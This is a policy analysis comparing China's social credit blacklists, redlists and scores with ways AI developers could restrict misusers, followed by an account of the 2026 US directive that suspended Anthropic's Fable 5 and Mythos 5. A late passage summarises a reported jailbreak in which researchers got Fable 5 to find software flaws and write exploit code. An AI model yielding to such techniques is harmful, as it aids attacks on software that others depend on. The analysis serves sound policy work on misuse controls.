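For an AI developer, the greater danger is that a patient attacker could build up points through good conduct before attacking. In the earlier example, a user who earned 10 points a month for prompt payment would have 150 points after five months. The user could then commit two serious cyber violations and still have the 60 points needed to pass. A cap on rewards would make this harder, but the developer can avoid the problem completely by not letting payments offset attacks.

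A points system also gives users with bad scores a reason to open new accounts. User B, with 55 points, would be better off starting again with 100. The developer could give newcomers a low score instead, but honest newcomers would then have to wait for tools they need.

Keeping the formula secret makes gaming harder, but it also makes mistakes harder to find. A user who can see only that a score fell from 65 to 55 does not know what to contest. The People's Bank of China, the country's central bank, now requires credit reporting companies to have scoring rules they can explain and information they can trace, according to its *PBC Officials Answer Press Questions*. The companies must also submit their methods and models to the bank.

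A developer can publish per-violation restrictions with less risk. If the rule is that users lose cyber access for a year after making an unauthorised attack, they can comply only by not attacking anyone. An attacker can still try to avoid detection, so the developer has reason to keep its detection methods private. But it can publish the rule and tell an accused user which act it believes took place.

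Many scores also rest on very little information. MERICS found that some Chinese model cities reported collecting more than a billion records, but even these cities produced at most one or two pieces of real credit data per resident. A score out of 1,000 looks precise but may therefore be based on only a fine and a volunteering certificate. Only about 15 per cent of people in Hangzhou had activated their score, 5 per cent in Xiamen and 1.5 per cent in Wuhu.

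Developers would face the same shortage where accuracy matters most. Suppose a developer has 2,000 vetted organisations, and 20 of them break the rules by sharing a login. Even if none of the 20 goes on to commit a cyber violation, the true risk could be as high as about 14 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. The developer would need about 300 such cases without a cyber violation to show that the risk was below 1 per cent. With only 20, it cannot tell whether the risk is 0.1 per cent or 5 per cent, so it has to look at why each organisation shared its login.

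## Whether listing changes behaviour

The Supreme People's Court publishes figures that make the judgment defaulter list look effective. According to Xi Danni, the courts cleared 2.67 million entries through credit repair in 2025, more than the 2.34 million they added. Clearances had exceeded new entries for seven quarters in a row. Shao Changmao, deputy head of the court's enforcement department, told Cao that the shrinking blacklist was a "positive signal".

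The court credits the list with the compliance of 18.85 million debtors, but it cannot tell how many of them would have paid anyway because it has no comparison group of similar debtors whom it left off the list. A listed debtor may pay for other reasons, such as because a customer's money has arrived or because the court has frozen a bank account.

In some cases it is fairly clear why a blacklisted person paid. China Daily's *Court blacklist derails debt defaulters* (2016) described a businesswoman surnamed Liang who had almost forgotten a five-year-old dispute when she learned she had been blacklisted. She was desperate to get home, and one of her employees deposited 400,000 yuan with the court the same day. One case cannot show how often this happens. The tax authorities' blacklist seems less effective. China Daily's *Regulator plans blacklist to prevent corporate tax offenses* reported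 that 998 companies had cleared their dues by the end of 2017, when 7,294 were on the list.

The courts have also changed whom they list. New entries fell by 23.4 per cent in 2024, the first decline since the list began, and the financial news service 智通財經 (2025) attributed this to courts separating debtors who will not pay from those who cannot. A shorter list may therefore reflect a narrower rule rather than more honest debtors. Removal also does not always mean that the creditor was paid, because under the court's 2017 rules listings on most grounds expire after two years.

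### Four ways a list could work

A list can deter people who are not yet on it. It can incapacitate people already on it by taking away what they would need to repeat the violation. It can also shame them in front of people they know, or inform trading partners about whom to avoid or seek out.

A list can deter only people who know about it before they act. Incapacitation works even on someone who has never heard of the list, provided they cannot get what they were denied from another source.

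### Fear of a bad record

*失信惩戒、威慑溢出与共同股东联结企业纳税遵从* (Lai and Liu, 2025) tested whether the judgment defaulter list deters tax avoidance by companies that are not on it. The study used 19,155 yearly records of companies on China's stock markets from 2014 to 2022. Some of these companies had a shareholder with a stake of at least 5 per cent who also held a stake in a blacklisted company. Tax avoidance was measured as the gap between a company's official tax rate and the rate it actually paid, averaged over five years. The gap was 0.72 percentage points narrower in the linked companies than in the others.

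This is one of the few results about a list alone, rather than a score or a package of reforms. However, it concerns tax paid by companies related to the blacklisted one, not by the blacklisted company itself. The effect is small compared with the usual differences between companies. Lai and Liu controlled for differences between years and industries but not for lasting differences between individual companies, so a cautious investor's companies might have paid more tax whether or not one of them was blacklisted.

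Punishment can deter misconduct even without a list. Wei and Yu (2026), in *税务处罚如何影响企业税收遵从？*, studied tax records from one large province for 2019 to 2022 and found that ordinary tax penalties reduced evasion by the companies that received them and by similar companies that did not.

Experiments with borrowers provide better evidence because researchers can randomly choose who receives a warning. In *What If Borrowers Were Informed about Credit Reporting?*, Liao, Martin and colleagues (2021) sent text messages to new customers of a Chinese lending platform and told some of them that the lender would report repayment or default to the central bank's credit registry. The lender reported all of these loans, so customers who were told about the reporting differed from the others only in what they knew.

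Two other experiments tested shame. *Shaming Microloan Delinquents* covers loan applicants in 40 Chinese villages. Some of them read on the application form that the lender might write late payers' names on a blackboard outside its village office. *Social Collateral* (Diep-Nguyen and Dang, 2020) covers credit card customers in Vietnam who had agreed that the bank could tell an acquaintance if they fell behind. The bank then drew lots to decide whose acquaintances it would tell.

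| Experiment | What borrowers learned | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Liao and colleagues, 1,464 borrowers | After taking the loan, that the registry would record it | Defaults 5.9 percentage points lower, against a usual rate of about 10 per cent |
| Liao and colleagues, 2,631 borrowers | The same, before deciding whether to take the loan | Defaults 3.7 points lower |
| *Shaming Microloan Delinquents* | The village might see their names | Share of borrowers who paid late down 18.6 per cent, from 79.5 per cent |
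| Diep-Nguyen and Dang | An acquaintance would hear of late payment | Late payment down 2.2 points, or about a fifth |

A central bank record differs from a court blacklisting, but borrowers risk being refused later under either, and the effect of a single text message is remarkably large. Fear was probably not the only reason, since borrowers who received the warning in the second experiment were 3.3 percentage points more likely to take the loan, apparently because they wanted a good record that other lenders could see.

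### Shame works better as a threat

Shaming people with overdue loans can make them less likely to repay. *Angry Borrowers* examines debt collectors in China who contacted the friends and family of such borrowers. The collectors had too much work to pursue every loan, so the study could compare the borrowers they pursued this way with similar borrowers they left alone. Contacting friends and family substantially increased defaults, especially among men and among borrowers who could easily get credit elsewhere.

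This result depends on correcting well for how collectors chose whom to pursue. A discussant of an early version of *Angry Borrowers* (2021) pointed out in slides that the raw default rate was lower, not higher, for the loans collectors had worked on. But another Chinese experiment, reported in *The Power of Non-Monetary Incentive* by Brusa, Luo and Fang, also found that timing matters. An early warning about telling a borrower's phone contacts worked as well as waiving the whole late fee, while reminders and financial penalties after the due date did little.

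If Chinese debtors respond the same way, the warning in a court's enforcement notice may change their behaviour more than the listing that follows. Listed debtors can still get off the list by paying, so they have a reason to cooperate that an angry borrower may lack.

### Information for trading partners

In April 2015, the tax authorities began publishing the names of all Class A taxpayers on one national website. *The Real Effects of Administrative Disclosure on Cross-Border Trade* (She, Yao and Zhao, 2026) followed 98,338 Chinese exporters from 2012 to 2017 and compared companies on the first list with the rest. Exports by the Class A companies rose 7.4 per cent relative to the others. The Class A companies gained new customers and sold more to existing ones.

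The gain seems to come from the information rather than from official benefits. A national package of 41 benefits for Class A companies arrived only in July 2016, and local privileges had existed before the names became public. The same exporter also gained more in countries whose buyers had no official platform for checking suppliers. The researchers could not see grades from before 2015, so they had to assume that companies with an A that year would have earned one earlier. The result held among companies whose finances and tax behaviour had barely changed.

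This is strong evidence for a redlist about one kind of conduct, but it doesn't show that a blacklist would drive customers away equally well. She and her colleagues cite research in which customers reacted only weakly when a company was shamed over tax. They also suggest that companies will advertise praise but not blame.

A grade can also affect how the company that holds it behaves. *纳税信用评级的避税治理效应研究* (Zhou, Liu and Lei, 2025) reports that corporate groups set up a smaller share of their subsidiaries in low-tax areas after their parent company received an A. The paper attributes this partly to the benefits of the grade and partly to the fear of losing a good reputation.

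### Taking away the means

The Chinese lists also block people directly. According to official figures from 2018, repeated by Agarwal, Gu and colleagues (2024) in *Regional Power*, a single bank had refused 1.36 million loan and credit card applications from judgment defaulters. This is incapacitation in the strict sense, because nobody can default on a loan they never received. But the bank does not know how many of these applicants would have repaid, so the refusals do not show how many defaults were prevented.

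According to the same figures, 12.22 million people were barred from buying plane tickets. A flight ban only pressures debtors to pay and does not stop anyone from defaulting.

### Results from the pilot cities

Many Chinese economists have studied the cities where the central government first tried social credit reforms, comparing companies there with companies elsewhere before and after the reforms began. If the two groups would otherwise have developed in parallel, any new gap between them is the effect of the reforms.

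Zuo, Qiu and Jiang (2023), in *社会信用体系建设能否抑制企业环保失信？*, give the clearest estimate of the effect. Among publicly traded companies in heavily polluting industries, environmental violations from 2012 to 2019 were 13.49 per cent less frequent in pilot areas than a comparison with non-pilot areas would predict. The result held in several checks, including one for other differences between regions.

Researchers have credited the same reforms with several other benefits. Cao, Kong and Tao (2022), in *中国社会信用体系改革试点效果评估*, found more socially responsible activity by companies between 2009 and 2017. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Does Improvement of the Social Credit Environment Facilitate Companies' Introduction of Foreign Investment?*, found more foreign investment between 2008 and 2022. Zhang, Xia and colleagues found less wasteful investment between 2012 and 2023. Han and Li (2026), in *社会信用体系建设何以培育新时代企业家精神？*,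 found more entrepreneurial spirit between 2010 and 2023.

It is at least as likely that the pilot cities were improving for other reasons as that one reform produced all these changes. Cities that volunteer for a pilot, or that the government trusts to run one, may have better officials. A drop in recorded violations could also be the result of fewer inspections.

Even if the effects are real, they can be attributed only to the whole package of measures. A pilot city could publish blacklists, connect its databases, reward redlisted companies and run a points scheme in the same few years, so the 13.49 per cent figure does not show whether lists or scores caused the effect.

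### Harm to debtors and their neighbours

A bad record can also reduce a debtor's ability to pay. Diep-Nguyen and Dang cite Swedish research by Bos, Breza and Liberman (2018), in which people's employment improved significantly after negative credit information about them disappeared. If Chinese employers react to a listing as Swedish employers seem to react to a credit record, a listed debtor may lose the wages needed to repay the creditor.

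*Life after (Soft) Default* (2023) found that people in the United States who had fallen behind on their debts still had credit scores about 40 points lower six years later. Those who had defaulted on large amounts also had lower incomes and had moved to poorer areas. The credit record may have caused some of this, but the job loss or overborrowing that led to the default may have too.

Publishing defaulters' names can affect people who owe nothing. Agarwal and colleagues compared the card spending of 432,088 people between June 2013 and December 2015 with the number of judgment defaulters their local courts published. When that number rose by one percentage point, residents' spending fell by about 10 per cent in the following month. They cut non-essential spending, and the effect disappeared after about three months. The number of defaulters did not help predict the local economy, so residents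 were apparently reacting to the news itself. If the percentage point refers to a share of residents, though, it is a very large rise, because MERICS found only about 0.5 per cent of the model cities' population on any blacklist.

Ye, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *城门失火，殃及池鱼？*, found that in regions with more defaulting companies, other companies had more trouble getting finance. The defaults probably explain this more than the list does, because banks lose money on unpaid loans whether or not a court publishes the names.

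### What carries over to AI

Deterrence should carry over best to vetted customers, because they have given the developer their real identity and would lose tools they cannot easily replace. An anonymous user who can sign up again with another email address has much less to fear. A developer could test this with little effort by using Liao and colleagues' method and sending a clear warning to a random half of its new customers.

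Shame is a weaker tool because AI developers rarely name the people they ban. Anthropic did publicly accuse three Chinese companies of copying its models, but those companies could respond with their own account of events. Borrowers with other sources of credit reacted worst to shaming, and most AI users similarly have other models they can use.

A developer could benefit if clients saw a security company's vetted status as a sign of quality, because the company would then have a commercial reason to protect that status, much as Class A exporters do. But some companies would apply for it only to advertise it.

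Incapacitation is harder to achieve than in Chinese banking, where every bank can check the same list of defaulters. Let s be the share of banned misusers who move to another provider, open a new account or download a model, and let r be the share of the original harm they can still do there. The ban then prevents this share of the harm:

1 − s × r.

Suppose 80 per cent of banned misusers switch to another model. The ban prevents only 28 per cent of the harm if the other model lets them do 90 per cent as much, but 76 per cent if it lets them do only 30 per cent as much. A ban from the most capable security model is therefore much more useful than a ban from an ordinary chatbot, though it becomes less useful as downloadable models catch up. Even a short delay may help if defenders repair the flaw that misusers would have exploited in the meantime.

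Developers' published figures do not give s or r. Anthropic's figure of 11.4 million bans measures enforcement, and OpenAI's completion rates for each security tier measure how its models respond to requests. Neither measures how much misuse was prevented. A banned user who returns under another name can be banned again, which raises the number of bans without reducing misuse.

A developer could learn more from its own backlog. If reviewers cannot reach every flagged account in time, and which ones wait is random, the developer can compare the accounts they reached with those they did not. *Angry Borrowers* relies on the same kind of delay. The developer would still need help from other providers to see where the banned users went. It should not leave a dangerous account open for the sake of the comparison.

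### Lists against scores

None of these studies directly compares per-violation restrictions with a unified score. The pilot-city research mixes the two. The Class A results concern a grade based on tax compliance and related record-keeping, which is much narrower than a score that also counts blood donations and traffic tickets. They show that a grade covering one field can be informative, but not whether a general grade would be.

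The main reason to prefer per-violation restrictions is therefore that they can remove the capability each user misused, which a single score cannot do. The comparison needed to show whether they also change behaviour more is missing. A developer could run it on minor violations, such as sharing a login, by randomly assigning offenders to lose either the capability concerned or points that affect all their access. It would then count each group's repeat violations and new accounts under other names, and measure how much honest work each group lost.

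## Where China's dependence on a central state registry fails

Chinese agencies, banks and transport companies act on one another's listings without examining the original case, so they all depend on the state's records. Some failures happen because everyone consults the same central registry. Others happen because one state authority makes the rules, decides the cases and keeps the records, or because officials have done the work badly or left it unfinished. Anyone planning a shared list elsewhere needs to know which cause is at work, because better software and training can fix only poor execution.

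### How a record travels

*China's Corporate Social Credit System* (Schaefer 2020), a report by the consultancy Trivium China for a US congressional commission, describes how a company's record is shared. A local inspector fines a factory and enters the penalty in the agency's own database under the company's unified social credit code. The database sends a copy over an encrypted link to the central credit platform, which adds it to the company's national file. Other agencies can consult the file, and Credit China publishes the public parts. If the record is a blacklisting, each agency that has agreed to honour that list applies its own restriction. A court's listing of a judgment defaulter also reaches the platform, though the court keeps and publishes its own national list.

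Under a 2016 catalogue, about 75 per cent of the records on companies were open to the public. The rest included sensitive material such as details of criminal cases.

China centralizes the company code, the technical standards, the platform and the Credit China website. The National Public Credit and Geospatial Information Centre runs the platform and the website for the planning commission. Nearly everything else is decentralized, including inspections, listing decisions, case files and enforcement. By 2020, at least 100 government bodies had commissioned their own credit platforms, and a city or district typically paid about 3 million yuan for one. Eleven national agencies ran public databases for their own sectors.

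The market regulator ran a second national website for company records. Policy documents said it would show records from every agency, but in June 2020 it showed only the regulator's own. Schaefer suggested that the regulator was either behind schedule or in a dispute over sharing data.

Trivium compared ten agencies' databases with Credit China to see how many of their records had reached the central platform. About 89 per cent of the blacklist records from customs and the tax authorities appeared there, but only about 25 per cent of those from the transport ministry, 20 per cent of those from the industry ministry and none from the housing ministry. MERICS based its low figures on sharing on this comparison, so they describe agencies such as the housing ministry better than customs or the tax authorities.

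The March 2025 guideline is meant to simplify the route. Credit China is to publish all public credit records, and sector regulators should in principle stop publishing records from outside their own fields. This would leave fewer official copies in which an old entry could remain.

### The provincial lists in 2019

The scattering is easiest to see on the provincial websites. Engelmann, Chen and colleagues (2021) examined these sites between June and December 2019 for *Blacklists and Redlists in the Chinese Social Credit System*. After an earlier study of Beijing's records, they tried to cover all 31 provincial-level divisions on the mainland, but Chongqing's server never responded, which left 30.

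The study found 273 blacklists and 154 redlists. Shanxi had 35 blacklists, while Hebei, Gansu and three other divisions each had one blacklist and one redlist. Wealth, population and geography did not explain these differences. The judgment defaulter list was the only blacklist in every division. Twelve divisions had a blacklist for tax violations, eight for unpaid migrant workers and seven for environmental violations. No redlist existed in every division, and three divisions had an empty one.

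Each website ran on its own server with its own design and database. Guangxi's site let visitors page through 6,852 screens of ten blacklist records each, whereas Shanghai's showed ten records and required a search for any others. None of the sites displayed a score or ranked people by how badly they had behaved, but five showed how many records a person or company had.

The study then compared the contents of entries on the defaulter list and the Class A taxpayer list. For divisions without a taxpayer list, it used another redlist.

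| Information in the entries | Defaulter list (28 divisions with records) | Redlist (25 divisions with records) |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying number | 14 | 24 |
| Source or responsible authority | 23 | 21 |
| Reason for listing | 24 | 16 |
| Whether the duty had since been met | 12 | – |
| Removal or expiry date | 6 | 6 |

Three more divisions gave an older organisation code for defaulting companies, and three gave only a person's name. An employer cannot tell whether an entry without a removal date should still be listed. Only eight of the 30 websites offered a standard way to contest a record.

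The team took whatever records it could retrieve, thousands from some sites and fewer than a hundred from others. The survey is therefore good evidence of how much the sites differed, but it cannot show how many entries were wrong. It also predates most of the reforms.

### Wrong and stale entries

A shared registry passes its errors on to everyone who relies on it. The lawyer Li Xiaolin was listed over an order he thought he had dealt with. An airline that turns away someone in his position cannot settle the dispute, because it receives only a name and has no reason to see the case file.

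A person's blacklisting can also affect their employer. A US company told Trivium that it could not take part in a large trade fair because senior staff were on a blacklist for violations unrelated to the company. Schaefer knew of no rule that required this. If one of those listings had been a mistake, the company would have been kept out of the fair because of it and would have had no record of its own to correct.

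Scattering records across platforms produces a different error. MERICS found a foreign company whose serious offence appeared on one official platform but was missing from another that should have shown it. A customer who checked only the second platform would have thought the company had a clean record. Websites can also keep showing old entries that other sites have removed.

The credit repair measures require government systems to update one another promptly. If a private credit service's record differs from Credit China's, Credit China's record prevails. This rule should remove outdated copies, but it also requires private services to replace correct information when Credit China is wrong.

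Mistakes in the registry spread widely because it is centralized, while entries that remain listed after they should have been removed are mostly the result of poor execution. Centralizing the registry further would reduce the number of overdue entries but make mistakes spread slightly more widely.

### Who corrects the record

Credit China sends objections, like applications for repair, back to the body that made the finding, under the measures' principle that "whoever makes the finding handles the repair". This is practical because the agency has the evidence, and the staff of a national website cannot know whether a factory in Chongqing mislabelled its noodles. But the agency is then checking its own work, and may have to admit that one of its officials made a mistake.

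A company can still challenge the penalty itself before a higher authority or a court, but it may be notified too late to do so. Two multinationals told Trivium they learned of penalties only after the appeal deadline had passed.

Schaefer warned that some companies would pay a penalty they thought unfair, because payment is a condition of removing the record and an appeal may annoy the authorities. Official repair figures are therefore hard to interpret. Some 285,000 businesses in Beijing completed credit repair in the first half of 2026, according to 中新网's *上半年北京28.5万户经营主体完成信用修复* (2026), but that total would include any company that gave up a good objection along with those that had broken the rules and reformed.

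Late notices are a failure of execution that the agencies could fix, but there is no outside reviewer because the state owns the registry. Letting the central platform overrule agencies would help with careless local decisions, though the state would still be reviewing its own decisions.

### New purposes for old lists

Engelmann and colleagues returned to the provincial websites in late February and March 2020 and could reach 25 of them. Fifteen already had coronavirus blacklists and ten had coronavirus redlists. The blacklists covered people who broke quarantine, held gatherings during lockdown, sold fake protective products or ran unlicensed ambulances.

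One blacklist entry from Henan concerned a pharmacy that usually sold a pack of two masks for 18 yuan. During the outbreak it sold 20 packs at 40 yuan each, earning 440 yuan more than it would have at the usual price. The market regulator fined it 80,000 yuan, more than 180 times the extra income. The entry recorded that the pharmacy had paid the fine, restored the price and apologised. The violation was real, but listing it publicly added little to a fine that large.

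The pandemic also made the system more lenient in some ways. MERICS reported a grace period for debtors who would otherwise have been blacklisted, and more flexibility for companies that were late with wages. An authority that can extend the lists within weeks can relax them just as quickly.

Other extensions had nothing to do with an emergency. In April 2019 a labour official in Zhejiang Province announced plans to use social credit against "malicious, frequent job-hoppers", although Chinese law allows workers to end their contracts. The province dropped the idea after a public outcry. Some public schools refused places to children whose parents were on the defaulter list, even though the official restriction applies to expensive private schools.

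A registry makes such extensions easy. A city that wants to punish a new kind of conduct would normally have to design a penalty and find someone to enforce it. With joint punishment already in place, it can add a list and rely on restrictions that other agencies apply. Because the state owns the registry, the authorities that use it also decide what it is used for. The Zhejiang plan and the school exclusions also involved local officials misreading or stretching the rules, which firmer central control might have prevented.

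The planning commission's 2025 catalogue limits what agencies may record, but provinces and cities can add a supplement if a local regulation provides for it. The catalogue also has a category for information that businesses supply voluntarily, which includes carbon emissions, water and electricity use, and marital status, but a small firm that needs a loan may not feel free to withhold any of these.

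Local governments also continue to make their own rules. Chaoyang, a city in the north-eastern province of Liaoning, passed a social credit regulation in June 2026 that defines social credit broadly enough to include keeping private agreements as well as obeying the law. The 2025 guideline calls for a full assessment of new credit policies before they take effect, to prevent overuse. It also encourages online platforms to jointly restrict dishonest traders, which would extend the consequences of a bad record further into private business.

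### Use against critics

In 2020, parents in Inner Mongolia took their children out of school to protest a curriculum taught in Mandarin. According to MERICS, the authorities threatened to blacklist them. This threat is the clearest documented attempt to use the lists against political opposition. Anqing also blacklisted a resident over an ambulance video, but that was closer to censoring bad news.

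Foreign companies have faced similar pressure. In 2018 China's civil aviation authority threatened to blacklist 44 international airlines unless they stopped listing Taiwan separately from China on their websites. It could pressure them over foreign websites because they needed access to Chinese airports.

There is less evidence that authorities list journalists or lawyers for their work. Li Xiaolin is a lawyer, but the listing rested on a court order. The ordinary procedure can still put a critic on the list without any abuse of the registry. Courts can order a public apology as well as a payment, and Schaefer notes that failing to apologise can put someone on the defaulter list. A journalist who loses a defamation case and refuses to apologise could therefore lose the right to fly. Whether that counts as political use depends mostly on whether the judgment was fair, which the listing process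 does not re-examine.

The rules for online speech matter more than these individual cases. A draft regulation still pending in 2020 would have let the internet regulator blacklist companies for spreading information that causes "negative social impacts", a phrase that could describe almost any embarrassing report. The 2025 catalogue includes an internet blacklist and lists the internet regulator, the police and the press authorities among the responsible bodies. That year's central guideline calls for closer credit supervision of livestreamers and independent online publishers.

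China has other, more covert systems for political policing, which is still not the lists' main purpose. MERICS describes a fairly clear division of labour between those systems and social credit. Trivium also did not find unequal treatment of foreign business. Of 51 US multinationals whose records it examined in 2020, 44 were on a redlist for paying their taxes. These included Google and FedEx, which had both been in political disputes with China.

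The lists are used politically mainly because the state owns them, and the government that a critic offends also writes the laws that the lists enforce. Keeping the records centrally increases the threat, since a single listing can affect travel, loans and contracts. Moving the records back to the cities would weaken the threat but not remove it, because cities can make such listings themselves, as Anqing did.

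### When the state should list itself

The state does blacklist some of its own companies. Trivium searched a commercial database of company records in 2020 and found 1,391 state-owned firms on the judgment defaulter list, including a large coal group in Sichuan and a water company in Shenyang. Courts have also listed local governments that had not paid small suppliers.

Most of these listings began when an outsider, such as a supplier, sued a state firm, won and asked the court to enforce the judgment, so the firm's own supervisors did not have to decide whether to embarrass it. Nobody has a comparable way to start a listing when a regulator ignores pollution or delays a licence without reason.

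Communist Party organisations are exempt from the system. MERICS found that, for government agencies, the system focused more on assessing performance and offering incentives than on imposing sanctions.

Under the 2025 guideline, a government body that breaks its commitments in procurement, investment deals or recruitment should have this entered in its credit record and lose the chance to apply for some state funds, pilot projects and awards. But the 2025 catalogue has no separate entry for such breaches, though it has entries for medical students who break an agreement to work in the countryside and for trainee teachers who break theirs. GMT8 Press reported that the 2026 edition still has 13 categories, though entries within them may have changed.

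State ownership causes this failure. An official who records a neighbouring department's broken promise gains little and may need that department's help next month. Better data links would not change this, but giving unpaid suppliers the right to file a record directly, without first winning a lawsuit, might.

### Personal data

Much of the documented exposure of personal data came from deliberate publication. In 2019, six of the 28 provincial websites with defaulter records published people's identity numbers, though it is unclear from the study whether any digits were hidden. Inner Mongolia and Shandong added buttons for sharing records on social media. A province that deletes a record from its website after the debtor pays cannot remove copies that neighbours have already shared.

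Publishing a listed person's identity number helps an employer distinguish them from someone with the same name, but it also helps a fraudster impersonate them. A website could instead let users who already have the number check for a match, without displaying it to everyone else.

In principle, Credit China now leaves out records about individuals, which removes the largest source of needless exposure apart from the courts' own list. This does less to limit sharing within the state. In 2020, companies and individuals could object to an incorrect record, but Schaefer found no provision that let them object to agencies sharing a correct one. The guideline issued since then is meant to clarify who is responsible for leaks at each step of transmission and to make leaks traceable.

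Some provinces made a poor choice by publishing the numbers, which a national standard could have prevented. The danger of a leak from the central platform, however, grows with every agency that connects. A hacker who broke into the platform might get the whole country's records, rather than the one city's records held in a local database.

### The case for one registry

A common registry makes it much harder for a punished company to start again in another city. It also stops companies from choosing a province for its short blacklist or lenient officials, but only if every province follows the same rules, and in 2019 they did not.

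One registry also gives people a single place to ask for help. With more offices, it is easier for agents to sell help to people who don't know where to go. In *“信用中国”包治所有信用问题？*, Liu Xinhai (2026) criticised a popular video for suggesting that Credit China could solve any credit problem. Bank credit reports, court listings and ratings on shopping platforms each have their own channels. Liu warned that people who confuse them may go to the wrong office or fall for agents who charge to "wash" a record.

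In 2025 the State Council planned a single point of entry for credit repair, and Credit China opens accounts for regulators that have no repair system of their own. But the courts and the central bank still keep separate records, so a debtor with negative records at both would gain nothing from the single point of entry.

Outsiders would also find one registry easier to check. Engelmann and colleagues needed six months to gain access to all the provincial sites and document their lists, and had to write separate software for different sites. A journalist or lawyer looking for unfair listings would face the same obstacles. With a common format, a researcher could count wrong or expired entries nationwide in days.

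Many foreign companies saw advantages too. In a 2020 survey by the American Chamber of Commerce in China, 42 per cent of members called the system a positive development and 8 per cent a negative one. Several US firms hoped to use the public files to check suppliers. Most of these companies expected to have good records, so their views are a poor guide to how a debtor would feel.

A rule can be uniform and still be bad. The courts' national list is among the most consistent parts of the system, yet it has put a company that failed to pay a 600-yuan fine alongside firms that defaulted on billion-yuan loans. If one city makes a rule like this, other cities can avoid it and show that they manage without it. A mistake in a national rule affects everyone, so no city can show what happens without the rule.

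The strongest arguments for a single registry concern identifiers, formats, deadlines and a common entry point. None of them requires a single body to decide every case, and China has not created such a body.

### How far the reforms answer the criticisms

Since 2020 the central government has dealt best with problems that better organization can solve. Agencies now have a national catalogue, fixed deadlines for credit repair and a duty to keep their copies of records consistent. These measures address much of the criticism about stale records and invented offences, at least on paper. A company fined in 2026 can find out when its record should be removed, information that most provincial sites did not provide in 2019.

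Economic Daily explained in October 2026 that repair changes a record's status from "not repaired" to "repaired" without deleting the history. Under the measures, the platform must also stop publishing and sharing the record. The record should then do no further harm, but because it still exists, a later rule could bring it back into use.

The reforms have done much less about the state's control of its own registry. Agencies still review their own findings, Party organisations remain exempt, and the speech laws that the lists help enforce are no narrower. More integration may make these problems worse. In 2020 a listing by the housing ministry did not reach Credit China, so an unfair one did limited damage elsewhere. If every listing now reaches Credit China promptly, unfair ones could do more damage.

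It is also unclear how well agencies follow the new rules, since the rules do not end the competition between agencies that *Trust is good, control is better* describes. The best figures on missing records are still from Trivium's 2020 comparison of agency databases with Credit China. Repeating the comparison would take little work, and adding a sample of repaired records would show whether the old entries had been removed.

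## Government permission to release and use AI models

A Chinese agency that wants to restrict a company can use a national registry and a published table of punishments. The US government had neither when it decided to restrict two AI models in June 2026, so it sent the developer a private letter. Within two weeks, officials were approving the organisations that could use the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

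### The June executive order

In April, Anthropic warned the US government that its Mythos model was very good at finding and exploiting software flaws. President Donald Trump responded on 2 June with an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The order tells officials to develop a classified test of how well AI models can attack computer systems. The director of the National Security Agency, a US intelligence agency, then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

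The order also asks officials to design a voluntary framework for these models. Under the framework, a developer can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", which are outside organisations that get the model before the public does. The developer and the government choose these partners together. The order sets no limit on how long the partners can have the model before its public release.

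One clause provides that nothing in this part of the order authorises a licensing requirement for new models. Another provides that the order creates no rights enforceable against the government in court, so an organisation that officials leave out cannot rely on the order to challenge that decision.

### The directive of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected partners in Project Glasswing.

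Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to get a licence before giving either model to a foreign national anywhere in the world. The letter applied "until further notice" and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026). The order even covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its customers' nationality in real time, so it cut off access for everyone, including Americans.

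In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern. Officials had told the company only verbally about a possible jailbreak, a technique for getting past a model's safeguards. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later explained that researchers at Amazon got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic found that weaker models could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

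If Anthropic's tests were right, the ban did little to keep attackers from doing what Amazon's researchers had done. The government could still have feared that a related technique would unlock the full abilities of Mythos 5, which had no equal at the time. That would have been a much better reason for the ban, but it was not in the letter.

The legal basis was also doubtful. Export rules allow the Commerce Department to tell a company privately, in an "is informed" letter, that it needs a licence for a particular transaction. Just Security, a legal website, noted that the department had regularly used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* identified two problems with using one here. First, the rule cited in the letter concerns military intelligence users from a limited set of countries, but the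 letter covered all foreign nationals. Second, a user of a hosted model receives only answers, not the weights or source code, so it is unclear that anything has been exported. Commerce could reply that distillation lets a rival copy a model, but its earlier rules did not treat merely potential access to technology as an export.

In a letter of 18 June, members of Congress also asked whether Commerce had followed the rules on public notice and consultation with other agencies (Office of Representative Sam Liccardo, 2026). In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that no interagency review had taken place and that none was required (S&P Global, 2026).

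### The stronger model returns first

In a letter on 26 June, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to more than 100 US companies and government agencies listed in an annex. The letter did not mention Fable 5, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Mythos 5 therefore became available again before Fable 5, although it has fewer safeguards. This makes some sense, because officials could examine each listed organisation but not every member of the public.

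The annex also covered the organisations' foreign employees. The original directive had not barred US citizens from using the models, but almost every large organisation employs foreign nationals, so in practice the annex determined who could use Mythos 5.

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol the same day to about 20 customers, whom it did not name. The Associated Press reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (AsiaOne, 2026) that the administration had approved them. OpenAI described the arrangement more mildly, saying it had limited the preview at the government's request and had told officials which partners were taking part. It also said that such a process should not become the long-term default, because it kept the best tools from defenders and other users.

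| Date in 2026 | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Public | Selected partners | Not yet released |
| 12 June | No customers | No customers | Not yet released |
| 26 June | No customers | More than 100 US organisations | About 20 customers |
| 1 July | Public | Approved US organisations, with talks on adding others | About 20 customers |
| 8 July | Public | Talks on adding others | Administration clears a broad launch |

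The licence requirement ended on 30 June, after 18 days. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time, though it also blocked more harmless programming requests. Anthropic had also promised to report security risks and to work with the government on the release of future models. Cyber Security News (2026) reported that Commerce kept the right to bring the controls back if Anthropic broke these promises or circumstances changed.

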